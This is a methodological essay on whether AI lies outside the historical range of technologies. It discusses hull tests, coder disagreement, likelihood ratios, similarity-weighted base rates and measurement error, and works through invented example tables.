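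Sambanis and Michaelides (2008), in *A Comment on Diagnostic Tools for Counterfactual Inference*, criticised the hull test as too severe, partly because more cases fail it when there are more variables and less data. King and Zeng (2009), in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, replied that such cases really are far from the data. If each of ten attributes has ten bands, there are 10 billion combinations to fill. They reran their critics' simulation and found that the average distance to the nearest match also grew with more variables and less data.

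The reply is convincing as a warning about thin evidence. But with only ten technologies scored on seven attributes, the same warning would apply to almost any new technology, so it would not make AI special. Hull membership may also be the wrong test of whether a prediction will succeed. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, found that a neural network's accuracy was more strongly related to closeness to the training cases than to hull membership.

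### Leaving out each past technology in turn

Before concluding anything from AI's position outside the hull, an analyst can check how often past technologies would also lie outside it. In this leave-one-out check, the analyst removes one past technology, draws the hull around the others, and sees whether the removed one lies outside. In the example, nuclear weapons, encryption, the Internet and electricity do, while steam and aviation do not. With four of the six outside, AI's position outside the hull would be unremarkable.

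*Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (Chatterjee, Diaconis and Holmes, 2025) shows that this share estimates the chance that the next case will fall outside the range. A zoologist can use the same logic to estimate the chance that the next animal will belong to a new species, based on the share of sightings that are the only one of their species. The method needs far more cases than attributes and assumes that the cases are independent draws from one source. Six famous technologies meet neither condition, so 67% is only a rough guide.

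On a single attribute, the highest- and lowest-scoring technologies lie outside the range of the rest unless they tie with another. If a new technology's score comes from the same distribution as those of N past technologies, the chance that it falls above or below all of them is 2/(N + 1). For a set the size of Vaynman and Volpe's, with 29 entries, that is about 7%. With ten unrelated attributes, the chance of falling outside the range on at least one is about 50%, and also checking for unusual combinations of attributes would raise the chance of finding something new.

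When there are many dimensions, checking whether a case lies outside the hull of the others no longer helps distinguish between cases. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem by Buchta showing that if there are only a few more cases than dimensions, every case eventually lies outside the hull of the others as the number of dimensions grows.

A stricter version compares each technology only with those that came before it, as a forecaster must with AI. In the invented example, every technology after steam lay outside the hull of its predecessors when it arrived, partly because there were so few of them. Forecasters would therefore have had to extrapolate every time.

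### Properties missing from the codebook

None of these measures detects an attribute that is missing from the list. If AI and electricity scored the same on every listed attribute, the distance between them would be zero, even if only AI could act on a goal without step-by-step instructions.

Adding that attribute would change the result. If every past technology scored 0 on it and AI scored 8, AI would be outside the range and the hull, however ordinary its other scores were. Mahalanobis distance could not be calculated, because the past scores on the new attribute would have no variance.

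Adding attributes can move a technology out of the hull but never back in, because any mixture of past cases that matches it on the longer list also matches it on the shorter one. Someone who wanted to show that AI is unprecedented could therefore keep adding attributes until AI fell outside the hull. Electricity would fall outside too if the list included an attribute such as "reaches homes as a current through wires". King and Zeng want researchers to settle the list of variables before they run the test. For a comparison of technologies, that means including an attribute only if researchers have reason to think it affects the outcome being forecast.

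### Location and disagreement

The range, the hull and both distances depend on where each technology's scores lie, not on how much coders disagree about them. An analyst first has to reduce the coders' scores to one point, usually their mean. If four coders all give a new technology 8 for state control, the mean is 8, and it is also 8 if two give it 6 and two give it 10. The variance is 0 in the first case and 5.33 in the second, but the range, the hull and both distances are the same.

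Mahalanobis distance measures how far a technology lies from the average of past technologies, relative to how much those past technologies vary. This is separate from how much coders disagree about a technology's scores, so they can agree perfectly on a score that no past technology has reached.

Meyer and Pebesma describe a similar gap in machine learning. Researchers often judge a prediction's uncertainty by how much a group of models differ in their predictions. In one example, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, made highly unreliable predictions outside the range of the data, but the individual trees' predictions varied no more there than within it.

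## Whether low reliability shows that AI is outside the historical range

Disagreement between coders does not measure where a technology lies, but it could still be evidence of it, as a fever is evidence of an infection. The argument from low reliability to the claim that AI is outside the historical range goes like this:

1. Researchers wrote the codebook with past technologies in mind, and coders apply it consistently to those technologies.
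2. Coders do not apply it consistently to AI.
3. The best explanation is that AI lacks features that the codebook takes for granted.
4. AI therefore lies outside the historical range.

Suppose a codebook measures state control by the number of factories in the world that can make the technology. This measure works for nuclear weapons and aircraft. For AI, one coder counts the few plants that make the most advanced chips, another counts the data centres where companies train models, and a third answers that copying a model takes no factory. Their scores differ because the measure only suits technologies made in one kind of factory.

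### How well the premises hold up

Nobody has tested whether coders apply such a codebook consistently to past technologies. If coders did agree closely, part of the reason could be that they have read similar histories of steam and electricity and are repeating their conclusions instead of applying the codebook.

Practice could also inflate agreement. Researchers often revise a codebook until coders agree about the practice cases, so agreement tends to be lower for any new case, even an ordinary one. A fair comparison would keep several past technologies, such as refrigeration and the telephone, out of the codebook drafting and coder training. For low agreement about AI to count as evidence that it is outside the historical range, it should be lower than agreement about those technologies.

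There is no direct evidence that coders are less consistent about AI either.

Even if AI lacks something the codebook takes for granted, it may still be inside the historical range, because it could resemble older technologies that the researchers left out of a codebook written for weapons and machines. The question about factories makes no more sense for double-entry bookkeeping or the alphabet, which people copied freely for centuries, than it does for AI. Coders would probably split over those too.

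### Do people disagree more about novel things?

The third premise assumes that unfamiliar things are harder to score consistently. Johnson and Proudfoot (2024) tested something close to this in *Greater Variability in Judgements of the Value of Novel Ideas*, which reports five studies:

- In a study of business pitches from the television programme *Shark Tank*, 1,927 people rated how novel the pitches were. Another 1,000 judged the value of the 250 most novel and the 250 least novel. Their judgements of the novel pitches were 7.28% more variable, according to Misirlisoy's *Why New Ideas Are Always Controversial*.
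- For films, the researchers used 523 audience evaluations from the Sundance Film Festival, as the University of Utah's *The fate of novel ideas* explains. Ratings varied more in the festival's experimental sections than in its traditional ones.
- Hospitality workers predicted how well 40 sandwiches would sell, and disagreed more about the unusual ones.
- A study of abstract art extended the test to things that people value for their looks.
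- In the last study, 401 investors saw reviews of a product. The average review was the same for everyone, but investors were 18% more likely to put money in when the reviewers agreed.

In an interview with Swift in *We already knew there’s a bias against creativity*, Johnson put the average effect size at 0.63 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, about three-quarters of highly novel ideas would divide people more than the average conventional idea does.

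These results give the argument some support, partly because people compared things that were about equally recent. Every film was a premiere, so recency alone does not explain why the experimental ones divided audiences. One of the experimental sections weakens the film comparison, however, because it shows midnight movies, which might divide audiences even if nothing about them were new.

The effect is also much smaller than the differences that would make AI stand out. In the invented table, coders' scores for AI have 13 times the variance of their scores for a past technology. The *Shark Tank* figure of 7.28% implies a variance ratio of at most about 1.15, even if the figure refers to standard deviations. No panel of realistic size could detect a ratio that small for a single technology.

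Part of the wider spread in ratings of novel ideas could come from the ends of the rating scales. Johnson told Swift that ratings of these ideas were more spread out even though their average was lower, whereas spread normally grows with the size of the numbers. That expectation is reasonable for open-ended quantities such as prices, but on a scale with a top score, ratings of well-liked conventional ideas have less room to vary.

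Johnson and Proudfoot argue that people disagree about novel ideas because they have few common reference points for them, so they fall back on their own knowledge and tastes. Johnson had seen this as a soldier in Afghanistan, after proposing that troops leave their armoured vehicles and look for buried bombs on foot. Some colleagues called the idea brilliant, and others expected Johnson to be dead within two weeks. Many of the critics were thinking of Iraq, where bombs usually contained metal and machines could find them. In this case people disagreed because they had two precedents to choose from, so their disagreement didn't show that the idea lacked a precedent.

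A variation on the sandwich study counts more directly against the argument. Misirlisoy reports that the researchers asked some hospitality workers to predict sales at a restaurant specialising in sandwiches no one had tried before. This time, the workers disagreed substantially more about the conventional sandwiches. These were well inside the range of known sandwiches, but they were hard to score because they did not suit the question.

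### Evidence from grant reviewers and startup judges

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, studied a kind of novelty much closer to an unusual combination of attributes. At a US medical school, 142 researchers each scored 15 research proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them. A librarian labelled the proposals with standard medical keywords, and a proposal counted as novel if many of its keyword pairs had never appeared together in the medical literature.

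The most novel proposals scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel ones, after adjustment for other differences. The spread of their scores was an estimated 19% smaller, with a standard error of 16 percentage points. The data are also compatible with an increase in spread of up to about 12%, so the study does not contradict the *Shark Tank* result, but it makes a large increase unlikely.

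The reviewers all seem to have marked strangeness down. Coders might do the same with AI. If they all gave it a low score for state control because no familiar type of control applied, their agreement would hide how badly the codebook fitted AI.

Startup judges disagreed slightly more about distinctive companies. Gius (2024), in *Disagreement Predicts Startup Success*, used scores for 2,650 startups from 67 competitions, with each startup scored by at least three judges. Gius measured distinctiveness by how much a company's description differed from the one most similar to it. An increase of one standard deviation in distinctiveness was associated with 4% to 7% more disagreement. Kappa across all startups was only 0.13, so judges disagreed widely about ordinary companies too.

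Clearer descriptions affected disagreement more than distinctiveness did. Disagreement about the same startup fell by around 20% in later rounds, usually after one or two months, when founders had revised their applications in response to feedback. It fell just as much in competitions where every judge was new, so the drop was not just a result of judges learning from one another. The businesses themselves are unlikely to have changed much in that time.

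The investors in Johnson and Proudfoot's last study treated disagreement as a sign of risk. In Gius's data, however, startups that divided the judges were no more likely to close, and they went on to raise more money. Disagreement also predicted reaching $1 million in yearly revenue, but only among the more distinctive half of startups. Gius interprets disagreement about ordinary startups as mostly noise. If the same is true of technologies, disagreement about AI would be more informative alongside separate evidence that AI is unusual.

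Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, studied papers submitted from 2017 to 2025 to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The variance of a paper's review scores had almost no correlation (−0.005) with a citation-based measure of disruption, meaning the paper's influence on the direction of later research. This is weaker evidence about novelty, because a paper can look ordinary to its reviewers and still change a field.

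### Disagreement between machine-learning models

Some machine-learning researchers use disagreement among neural networks to detect unfamiliar inputs. They train several networks on the same data, each from a different random starting point, and call the group a deep ensemble. The networks should agree about pictures like those in the training data, because they were all trained to give the same answers for such pictures. The data doesn't determine how they should respond to very different pictures, so their answers to those should diverge.

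Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that disagreement between neural networks often fails to separate familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones. They trained five networks to recognise 200 kinds of object. In a test with one set of nature photographs, they set the cut-off to classify 95% of one group correctly. Disagreement then misclassified 90% of the other group, while a single network's own uncertainty misclassified 59%.

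Disagreement between networks did badly at identifying unfamiliar pictures because each network was already unsure about them, and networks can only disagree strongly if they are confident of different answers. It worked best on pictures that researchers had selected because networks confidently misclassify them. Uncertainty could also hide disagreement on a panel of coders. If a technology baffles every coder and they all enter the middle score, the variance is zero.

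More recent results are more favourable. *probly* (2026), which introduces software for measuring uncertainty, reports that deep ensembles clearly outperformed a single network at detecting very unfamiliar images when the two were compared using estimates of uncertainty due to lack of knowledge.

Even if disagreement among networks is a good sign that an input is unfamiliar, disagreement among people is weaker evidence. The networks in an ensemble share the same pictures, labels and task, and differ only by chance, so they have few other reasons to disagree. Human coders have read different books, work for different employers and may picture different systems when they read "AI". Any of these differences can lead them to disagree, even about a familiar technology. They also read the same headlines and talk to one another, so they may agree about something that none of them understands.

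Xia and Bouganis got their best results by calculating a separate unfamiliarity score from each network and averaging the scores. A panel could copy this by having every coder rate how well each question in the codebook fits each technology. If most coders said the question about factories does not make sense for AI, that would be much better evidence of a poor fit than a wide spread in their answers to it.

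### Youth as a rival explanation

Generative AI has been in wide use for only a few years, and people often disagree about technologies at that age. The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker used the term "interpretive flexibility" in 1984 for the way different groups understand the same new object differently. Their best-known example is the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s, which athletic young men considered an exciting machine for showing off and many women and older men considered dangerous. The disagreement faded as manufacturers settled on the low-wheeled safety bicycle with air-filled tyres.

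If a panel had scored the bicycle for safety in 1880, its members might have disagreed as much as any panel does about AI. A panel scoring the bicycle today would have accident statistics and a standard design to work from. AI does not yet have either, since the term covers chatbots, software agents and guidance systems for drones.

In 2015, Daniele Rotolo, Diana Hicks and Ben Martin defined an emerging technology by its ambiguity, as well as its radical novelty, fast growth, coherence over time and prominent impact. If AI fits this definition, disagreement about it is expected and cannot show that AI differs from earlier technologies when they were emerging.

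Johnson made a similar point about electricity in an interview with Nautilus. People now know how useful it is because they use it every day, but when it was new they had to wonder whether it was safe and whether they would use it at all. The same article describes the "computerphobia" of the 1980s, when some people feared that computers would damage their health or replace them. This fear peaked in 1986 and slowly faded as people started using computers.

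Something can be recent without being novel, as when a new film is an entirely conventional romance. Novelty also depends on who is judging. *Does familiarity with an idea bias its evaluation?* distinguishes ideas that are new by collective standards from ideas that are new to a particular person. An AI engineer may know less about steam than about language models, and the reverse may be true of a historian, but neither person's unfamiliarity is evidence of where a technology lies relative to the historical range.

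New technologies are often promoted, which may add to the disagreement among coders. *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers* (2026) found that, among moderately novel papers, reviewers disagreed more about the novelty of those with more promotional language. The link was weak for papers with very high or very low novelty. AI companies advertise heavily, and some coders will believe the advertisements while others discount them.

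AI may also stay a young technology for longer than the bicycle did. If the leading systems change every few months, coders never have a settled design to score and could keep disagreeing about "AI today" for decades. Lasting disagreement would therefore not prove that AI is outside the historical range. A better test is to score AI as of a fixed date, such as January 2026, both now and in 2031, when much more of the record will be available.

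### Three cases

A vague rule can produce wide disagreement even about a technology inside the historical range, such as steam, which is one of the past technologies that define that range. Suppose a codebook asks how widely people use steam, without naming a date or a type of engine. Two coders think of steam locomotives, which have nearly disappeared, and score it 2. The other two think of the steam turbines that generate much of the world's electricity, and score it 5. The variance is 3, nearly as high as the 3.33 for AI in the invented table.

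Coders can also agree perfectly about something that has no precedent. A box that supplied a house with free electricity forever, and that anyone could build from kitchen scraps, would be unprecedented. Yet ten years after its release, every coder would give it a 5 for breadth of use and a 1 for state control, which would be close to the Internet's scores on those two attributes.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, report a real example of this. They trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then tested it on pictures of dogs. A standard distance measure applied to the network's learned features detected the dogs barely better than chance. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so it represented the two in much the same way. Similarly, coders whose codebook has no question about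 energy could not record what is strange about the box.

In the invented table, coders agree far less about AI than about any past technology, yet AI's mean score for state control is 3, near the middle of the past technologies' means.

The individual scores are more revealing than the mean:

| Coder | Internet | Nuclear weapons | AI | AI's score matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 1 | Internet |
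| B | 2 | 5 | 2 | Internet |
| C | 1 | 4 | 4 | Nuclear weapons |
| D | 1 | 5 | 5 | Nuclear weapons |

Every coder gave AI the same score as a past technology. Coders A and D might have chosen more extreme scores if the scale had allowed it, but B could have given AI a 1 and C a 5, and neither did. The coders disagree about which precedent to use for state control, but none has said that there is no precedent.

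### The inference as a likelihood ratio

The strength of the argument depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of high disagreement if AI is outside the historical range divided by the probability of high disagreement if AI is inside it. Multiplying the prior odds that AI is outside the range by this ratio gives the updated odds.

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 30% probability that AI is outside, which is odds of 3 to 7, or 0.43. High disagreement has a probability of 0.8 if AI is outside and 0.5 if it is inside, because youth and vague rules often cause it too. The ratio is 1.6, so the odds rise to 0.69 and the probability to about 41%. The result changes with the assumptions:

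| Probability of high disagreement if AI is outside | If AI is inside | Likelihood ratio | New probability that AI is outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 77% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 41% |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 26% |

The first row would apply if researchers had ruled out nearly all other causes of disagreement. The third row might apply if coders disagree about most young technologies. In the last row, disagreement counts slightly against AI being outside the historical range, because coders tend to react to very strange technologies in the same way, as Boudreau and colleagues' reviewers did to novel proposals.

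Johnson and Proudfoot's average effect size gives a rough idea of a realistic ratio. If disagreement is normally distributed with equal spread for novel and conventional ideas, 74% of novel ideas draw more disagreement than the median conventional idea, compared with 50% of conventional ideas. The ratio is about 1.5, which would raise the forecaster's probability from 30% to 39%. If disagreement about AI were in the top 5% for conventional ideas, the ratio would be 3.1 and the probability 57%.

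Those figures are probably too generous. They depend on treating a technology outside the historical range as equivalent to an unusual sandwich or business pitch, and they come from comparisons in which both kinds of idea were new. When an analyst compares AI with electricity today, one technology is young and the other is old, so youth alone could explain much of the difference.

Disagreement on more attributes does not necessarily strengthen the case. If coders disagreed about AI on five attributes and the evidence from each were independent, a forecaster could apply the factor of 1.6 five times and reach 82%. But a single cause, such as coders using two meanings of "AI", could produce all five disagreements, and then the other four would add almost no evidence to the first.

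### A study that would separate the explanations

A study could separate these explanations by having one panel score AI alongside past technologies at an early stage. Nuclear fission in 1939 and the internet in 1993 would be good cases. The panel would have to use as-of-date coding, scoring each technology only on what was known at the time.

For fission, coders would receive documents written before the end of 1939. At the start of that year, two German chemists had reported evidence that neutrons could split uranium, but physicists disagreed about what would follow. By Leo Szilard's later account, Enrico Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10%. Szilard took the danger seriously enough to help Albert Einstein warn President Roosevelt about a new type of bomb. A coder would have to score state control without knowing whether a bomb was possible or how much uranium it would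 need.

The internet of 1993 could also be interpreted in several ways. CERN, the European physics laboratory, had just made the World Wide Web software free, which suggested that governments would struggle to contain the technology. But the US National Science Foundation still restricted commercial traffic on its main network, so a coder could reasonably have given state control a high score.

The same panel should also score both technologies as of today, several other young technologies such as quantum computing, and past technologies that researchers kept out of the codebook's development. A random half of the coders would receive precise definitions and the other half only names. The explanations predict different results:

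| Explanation | Fission in 1939 and the internet in 1993 | Past technologies kept out of the codebook's development | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youth | Wide spread, much narrower for the same technologies as of today | Narrow spread | Wide spread, which shrinks when coders rescore the same date years later |
| Vague rules | Wide spread without precise definitions | Wide spread without precise definitions | Wide spread without precise definitions |
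| A codebook fitted to its own examples | Wide spread if researchers kept them out of its development, whatever the date | Wide spread | About the same spread as for other technologies kept out |
| AI is outside the range | Narrower spread than for AI | Narrower spread than for AI | Wide spread that precise definitions and time do not remove |

More than one explanation could be true, so the researchers should compare how much each contributes to the spread in AI scores. If precise definitions halved the spread and rescoring AI as of a fixed date halved it again, only a quarter of the original spread would be left for other causes to explain.

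Coders should also score every technology twice. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people's ratings become less stable as the task gets harder, so if coders' first and second scores for AI differ a lot, the panel's disagreement may reflect difficult judgements more than opposing views.

Hindsight is the main obstacle to as-of-date coding. Coders know that fission led to the bomb and that the internet spread everywhere. This knowledge will probably pull their scores together, so the results would understate how much a technology's youth lowers agreement. Researchers could use coders who know little of the history, replace the technologies' names with neutral descriptions, and ask coders afterwards which technology they thought each description referred to. They should also include technologies that disappointed, such as the autogyro, an early rival of the helicopter,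 because coders could guess the outcomes from a list of famous successes.

Language models trained only on old texts could serve as a check on hindsight. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper about historical Polish models, mentions a family of models with cut-off years from 1913 to 1946, which might cover fission in 1939. The yearly models it lists for recent decades start in 1999, too late for the internet in 1993. Training texts can accidentally include later facts, so researchers have to test the models for knowledge of later events. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built a set of 2,344 historical events partly for such tests.

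These models cannot replace the panel, since their disagreements may have little to do with those of human experts. Even current models from different developers use a scale differently. When Huang had five of them rate how disruptive papers might be, they ranked the papers fairly similarly (average rank correlation 0.60) but agreed less on the ratings themselves (average weighted kappa 0.28). A historical model would be more useful for checking the human average. If people scored fission's importance as of 1939 far higher than a model with no knowledge of the bomb, hindsight would be a likely reason.

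Two historical cases are too few for a conclusion, because even if AI were no different from fission in 1939 and the internet in 1993, it would have the widest spread of the three one time in three. A larger set would reduce that chance and let researchers estimate both probabilities in the likelihood ratio. They could use today's knowledge to decide whether each technology turned out to lie outside the range of its predecessors, and the as-of-date scores to measure how much coders disagreed about it when it was new.

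Suppose researchers did this for 40 young technologies, half of which turned out to be outside the range of their predecessors. If coders disagreed widely on 16 of the 20 outside the range and on 10 of the other 20, the estimated probabilities of wide disagreement would be 0.8 and 0.5, as in the forecaster's example. The 95% interval for the likelihood ratio would run from about 1.0 to 2.6. A forecaster who started at 30% could then end up between 30% and 53%.

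## What unreliable scores do to a base rate

A base rate is the share of past cases in which some outcome occurred. A forecaster who thinks that some past technologies resemble AI more than others can use a weighted share instead, in which the most similar technologies count most. Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler (2006), in *Empirical Similarity*, compare this to a homeowner who estimates the price of her house from the sales of other houses. The formula is:

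forecast = sum of (similarity × outcome) / sum of similarities

The outcome is coded 1 if it occurred and 0 if it did not. One suggested measure of similarity is e to the power of minus the distance between two cases. A past technology with the same score as AI has a weight of 1, one that differs by one point has 0.37, and one that differs by two points has 0.14.

There is some evidence that the method works. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, found that forecasts of film revenue based on similar films were better than those from regression models. But forecasters have many more films to learn from than they have major technologies.

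### One forecast for each coder

Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether AI will get a strong international regulator. In this invented example, nuclear weapons and aviation got one, while electricity, steam and the Internet did not. The forecaster gives each past technology its mean score for state control from the invented panel (4.75, 3.75, 3.25, 2.25 and 1.25), then tries each coder's score for AI.

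Coder D gave AI a 5. The weights are 0.78 for nuclear weapons, 0.29 for aviation, 0.17 for electricity, 0.06 for steam and 0.02 for the Internet. They add up to 1.33, of which nuclear weapons and aviation contribute 1.07, so the base rate is about 80%. The same calculation for the other scores gives:

| Score used for AI | Closest past technology | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: 1 | Internet | 7% |
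| Coder B: 2 | Steam | 13% |
| Coder C: 4 | Aviation | 64% |
| Coder D: 5 | Nuclear weapons | 80% |
| Panel mean: 3 | Electricity | 31% |

The four coders' base rates average 41%, ten points higher than the base rate for their mean score. The two figures differ because the base rate rises unevenly with the score, by 18 points between scores of 2 and 3 but by 33 points between 3 and 4. Using the mean score also gives the most weight to electricity, which is not the closest match for any individual coder's score.

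The better figure depends on why the coders disagree. If each coder has a one in four chance of being right about AI, the probability of the outcome is the average of the four base rates, 41%. If all four are making random errors around a true score of 3, 31% is better. Random error is an unlikely explanation here, because the same coders never differ by more than a point on any past technology.

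Neither figure shows the range from 7% to 80%. A government that starts preparing for a regulator when the probability reaches 50% would wait if it used either average, but would start now if it used the scores from either of two of the four coders. The average of 41% is also almost the same as the plain share of past technologies with a regulator, two in five, so the coders' disagreement has cancelled out nearly everything their scores for AI could have added.

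The forecaster could use each coder's own scores for the past technologies as well as for AI, which partly corrects for some coders being stricter than others. The base rates then become 4%, 10%, 71% and 76%, so the two camps are still far apart.

### How much distance should matter

The range also depends on how quickly similarity falls with distance (d):

| Similarity | Coders A, B, C and D | Average of the four | Using the mean score |
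|---|---|---|---|
| Falls slowly: e^(−d/2) | 19%, 24%, 54%, 63% | 40% | 36% |
| As above: e^(−d) | 7%, 13%, 64%, 80% | 41% | 31% |
| Falls quickly: e^(−2d) | 1%, 4%, 76%, 95% | 44% | 23% |

Gilboa and colleagues propose choosing the version that best predicts each past case from the others. For the five invented technologies, the total squared error is 1.45 for the slow version, 1.24 for the middle one and 1.23 for the fast one. These five cases therefore give some reason to reject the slow version, but they don't show whether coder D's score implies 80% or 95%.

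They also acknowledge that the method cannot detect trends, because its forecast is always an average of past outcomes. This matters if AI lies outside the historical range. If the scale had no upper limit and a coder gave AI a 50 for state control, the base rate would be 80%, the same as for a 5. Every past technology would be 45 points further away, so their relative weights would not change. A forecaster should therefore report the distance to the nearest past technology along with the base rate.

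### Errors in the scores of past technologies

With more cases, a forecaster might use regression to estimate how much the outcome changes with each extra point on an attribute. Random errors in the past technologies' scores make this relationship look weaker than it is, an effect called attenuation or regression dilution. Berglund (2012), in *Regression dilution bias*, gives the formula for one predictor:

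observed slope = true slope × reliability

Reliability is again the share of the variance in scores that is not error.

Suppose each extra point of state control brings the first international agreement on a technology 10 years sooner. If the true scores have a variance of 1.5 and a single coder's errors have a variance of 1, reliability is 1.5/2.5, or 0.6, and the regression will show an effect of only 6 years per point. Averaging four independent coders cuts the error variance to 0.25, which raises reliability to 0.86 and the estimated effect to 8.6 years. Averaging therefore helps with past technologies if the coders' errors are small and random, even though it is misleading for AI when the coders fall into two camps.

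The simplest correction, called regression calibration, is to divide the observed slope by the reliability, which here turns 6 years back into 10. *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* (Nab and Groenwold, 2021) applies it to blood pressure and kidney function in pregnant women. A single blood pressure reading had a reliability of 0.6. Before correction, an extra 10 points of blood pressure went with a rise of 1.18 units in creatinine, a marker of kidney function. After correction and adjustment for age, the rise was 2.04 units. The 95% interval also widened, from 0.14–2.23 to 0.22–4.23, because the correction magnifies the uncertainty along with the slope.

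In simulation-extrapolation, the researcher adds extra random error to the scores in several steps, records how much the slope shrinks at each step, and extends that trend back to the point of no error. This method gave 1.67 units for the same data. In Nab and Groenwold's simulations, its estimates were typically 19% too low, while regression calibration was nearly unbiased.

A forecaster does not always need to correct the slope for unreliable scores. Suppose a coder scores a new technology 2 points above the average for state control, with the same reliability of 0.6. On average, the true score is only 1.2 points above, because part of the high score is probably error. Applying the corrected slope of 10 years per point to those 1.2 points gives an agreement 12 years sooner than average, and applying the uncorrected slope of 6 years per point to the coder's 2 points gives the same result.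 Applying the corrected slope to the coder's 2 points would give 20 years, which is too many.

This balance no longer holds if coders score AI less reliably than past technologies. With the invented panel's variance of 3.33 for AI, a single coder's score has a reliability of 1.5/4.83, or 0.31. A score 2 points above average then implies a true score only about 0.6 points above average, and an agreement about 6 years sooner. The less reliable AI's score, the closer the forecast should be to the average for past technologies. This reasoning assumes that AI's true score comes from the same distribution as past technologies' true scores, which anyone who thinks AI is outside the historical range will reject.

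### When errors create relationships

In a linear regression with one predictor, random measurement error can only hide real effects, as TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) explain in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*. Many researchers believe this is true of measurement error in general. But with several predictors, random errors can also make effects look larger than they are, and errors related to the other variables can bias the results in any direction.

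Suppose that each point of state control changes the time to an agreement by 10 years, that barriers to entry have no effect, and that the two attributes have equal variance and a correlation of 0.7. If coders score barriers perfectly but state control with a reliability of only 0.6, a regression on both will show an effect of 4.3 years per point for state control and 4.0 for barriers. Barriers appear to have an effect because they help predict the true level of state control, which the coders' scores capture imperfectly.

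TeBlunthuis and colleagues use real data to show how classification errors can produce a false finding. They compared human and automated labels of toxicity for 448,000 comments from news sites. The automated classifier was 92% accurate, but it wrongly labelled comments as toxic more often when they mentioned racial or ethnic identity. Comments with more likes appeared slightly less toxic according to the classifier's labels, but there was no detectable relationship between likes and toxicity when the human labels were used.

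Coders who know the outcome could make a similar error when scoring technologies. For example, they might score nuclear weapons higher for state control because states signed a treaty on them. This would make the relationship between control and treaties look stronger than it is, and dividing by the reliability would exaggerate it further.

Some methods can correct for errors of this kind. Multiple imputation treats the true scores as missing data, fills them in several times with plausible values and combines the results. Maximum likelihood adjustment models the errors and the outcome together. In simulations by TeBlunthuis and colleagues, multiple imputation corrected for systematic errors in a predictor but not in the outcome, while their own version of maximum likelihood adjustment corrected for both. But both methods used a sample of cases with known true values, and no such sample exists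 for state control.

### Four ways to handle an unreliable attribute

If the coders still disagree after the codebook has been improved, the forecaster has to decide what to do with their scores. The table shows four options for the invented panel, whose interval alpha for state control is 0.59.

| Response | Base rate for AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Average the coders' scores | 31% | Uses a score for AI that no coder gave |
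| Run the forecast once per coder | 7%, 13%, 64% and 80% | Gives no single answer |
| Weight the attribute by its reliability | 33% | Reduces AI's differences along with the errors |
| Drop the attribute | 40% | Ignores whatever the attribute shows |

Averaging is common in research based on expert ratings, but Pemstein and colleagues consider it inappropriate when there is strong evidence that experts use the scale differently. Marquardt (2019), in *How and How Much Does Expert Error Matter?*, simulated expert errors in data on discrimination and the outbreak of conflict. Almost every way of combining the scores recovered the assumed link between more discrimination and more conflict, but the estimated size of the effect depended on the method. Averages were fairly robust in most simulations, while medians were among the worst methods. But Marquardt was estimating a relationship across many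 cases, where errors can partly cancel out, whereas a forecast for AI depends heavily on the scores for one case.

Running the forecast once per coder preserves the coders' disagreement. It also keeps each coder's scores together when there are several attributes, whereas averaging each attribute separately can produce a combination that no coder believes in. The resulting range of forecasts is not a confidence interval, because it tends to widen as more coders are added and it leaves out the uncertainty from having only five past technologies.

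Weighting by reliability requires a distance formula with a weight for each attribute. Gilboa and colleagues square the difference on each attribute, multiply it by that attribute's weight, add up the results and take the square root. The 33% in the table uses AI's mean score and a weight of 0.59 for state control, the only attribute in this example. Dropping state control is the same as setting its weight to zero, which leaves the plain share of two in five.

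### How dropping attributes can make AI look ordinary

Coders may disagree most about AI on the attributes where it differs most from past technologies. Suppose a codebook has two attributes. Every coder gives both AI and steam a 4 for breadth of use. Every coder also gives all the past technologies a 1 for the ability to pursue a goal without step-by-step instructions, but two give AI a 3 and two give it a 5.

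With equal weights and AI's mean score of 4 for pursuing goals, AI is 3 points from steam, its nearest neighbour. The coders' agreement about AI on that attribute, measured by r_wg, is only 0.33. Using this value as the attribute's weight cuts the distance to 1.7, and dropping the attribute cuts it to zero, which makes AI look identical to steam. Yet every coder puts AI at least 2 points above any past technology on this attribute, and they disagree only about the size of the gap.

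Whether the attribute is kept depends on the choice of reliability statistic. AI's scores are so far from those of the five past technologies that interval alpha for all six is 0.85, which passes the stricter of Krippendorff's customary cut-offs. For AI alone, r_wg is 0.33, below the usual minimum of 0.70. For the past technologies alone, alpha is undefined because all their scores are the same. A forecaster who picks the statistic after seeing the scores can therefore make AI look either unusual or ordinary.

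The argument for dropping an attribute is that it carries little information if nobody can score it consistently. Krippendorff warns that unreliable data reduce the chance of reaching valid conclusions. Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken write in *Content Analysis in Mass Communication* (2002) that when coding is unreliable, readers may justifiably doubt a study's results or even consider them meaningless.

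Keeping a noisy attribute can also make AI look more unusual than it is, because the forecaster can mistake coding errors for a difference between technologies. If AI and steam had the same true score for state control and the panel's disagreement were pure error, one coder's score for AI would still typically differ from another's score for steam by about 1.9 points (the square root of 3.33 + 0.25).

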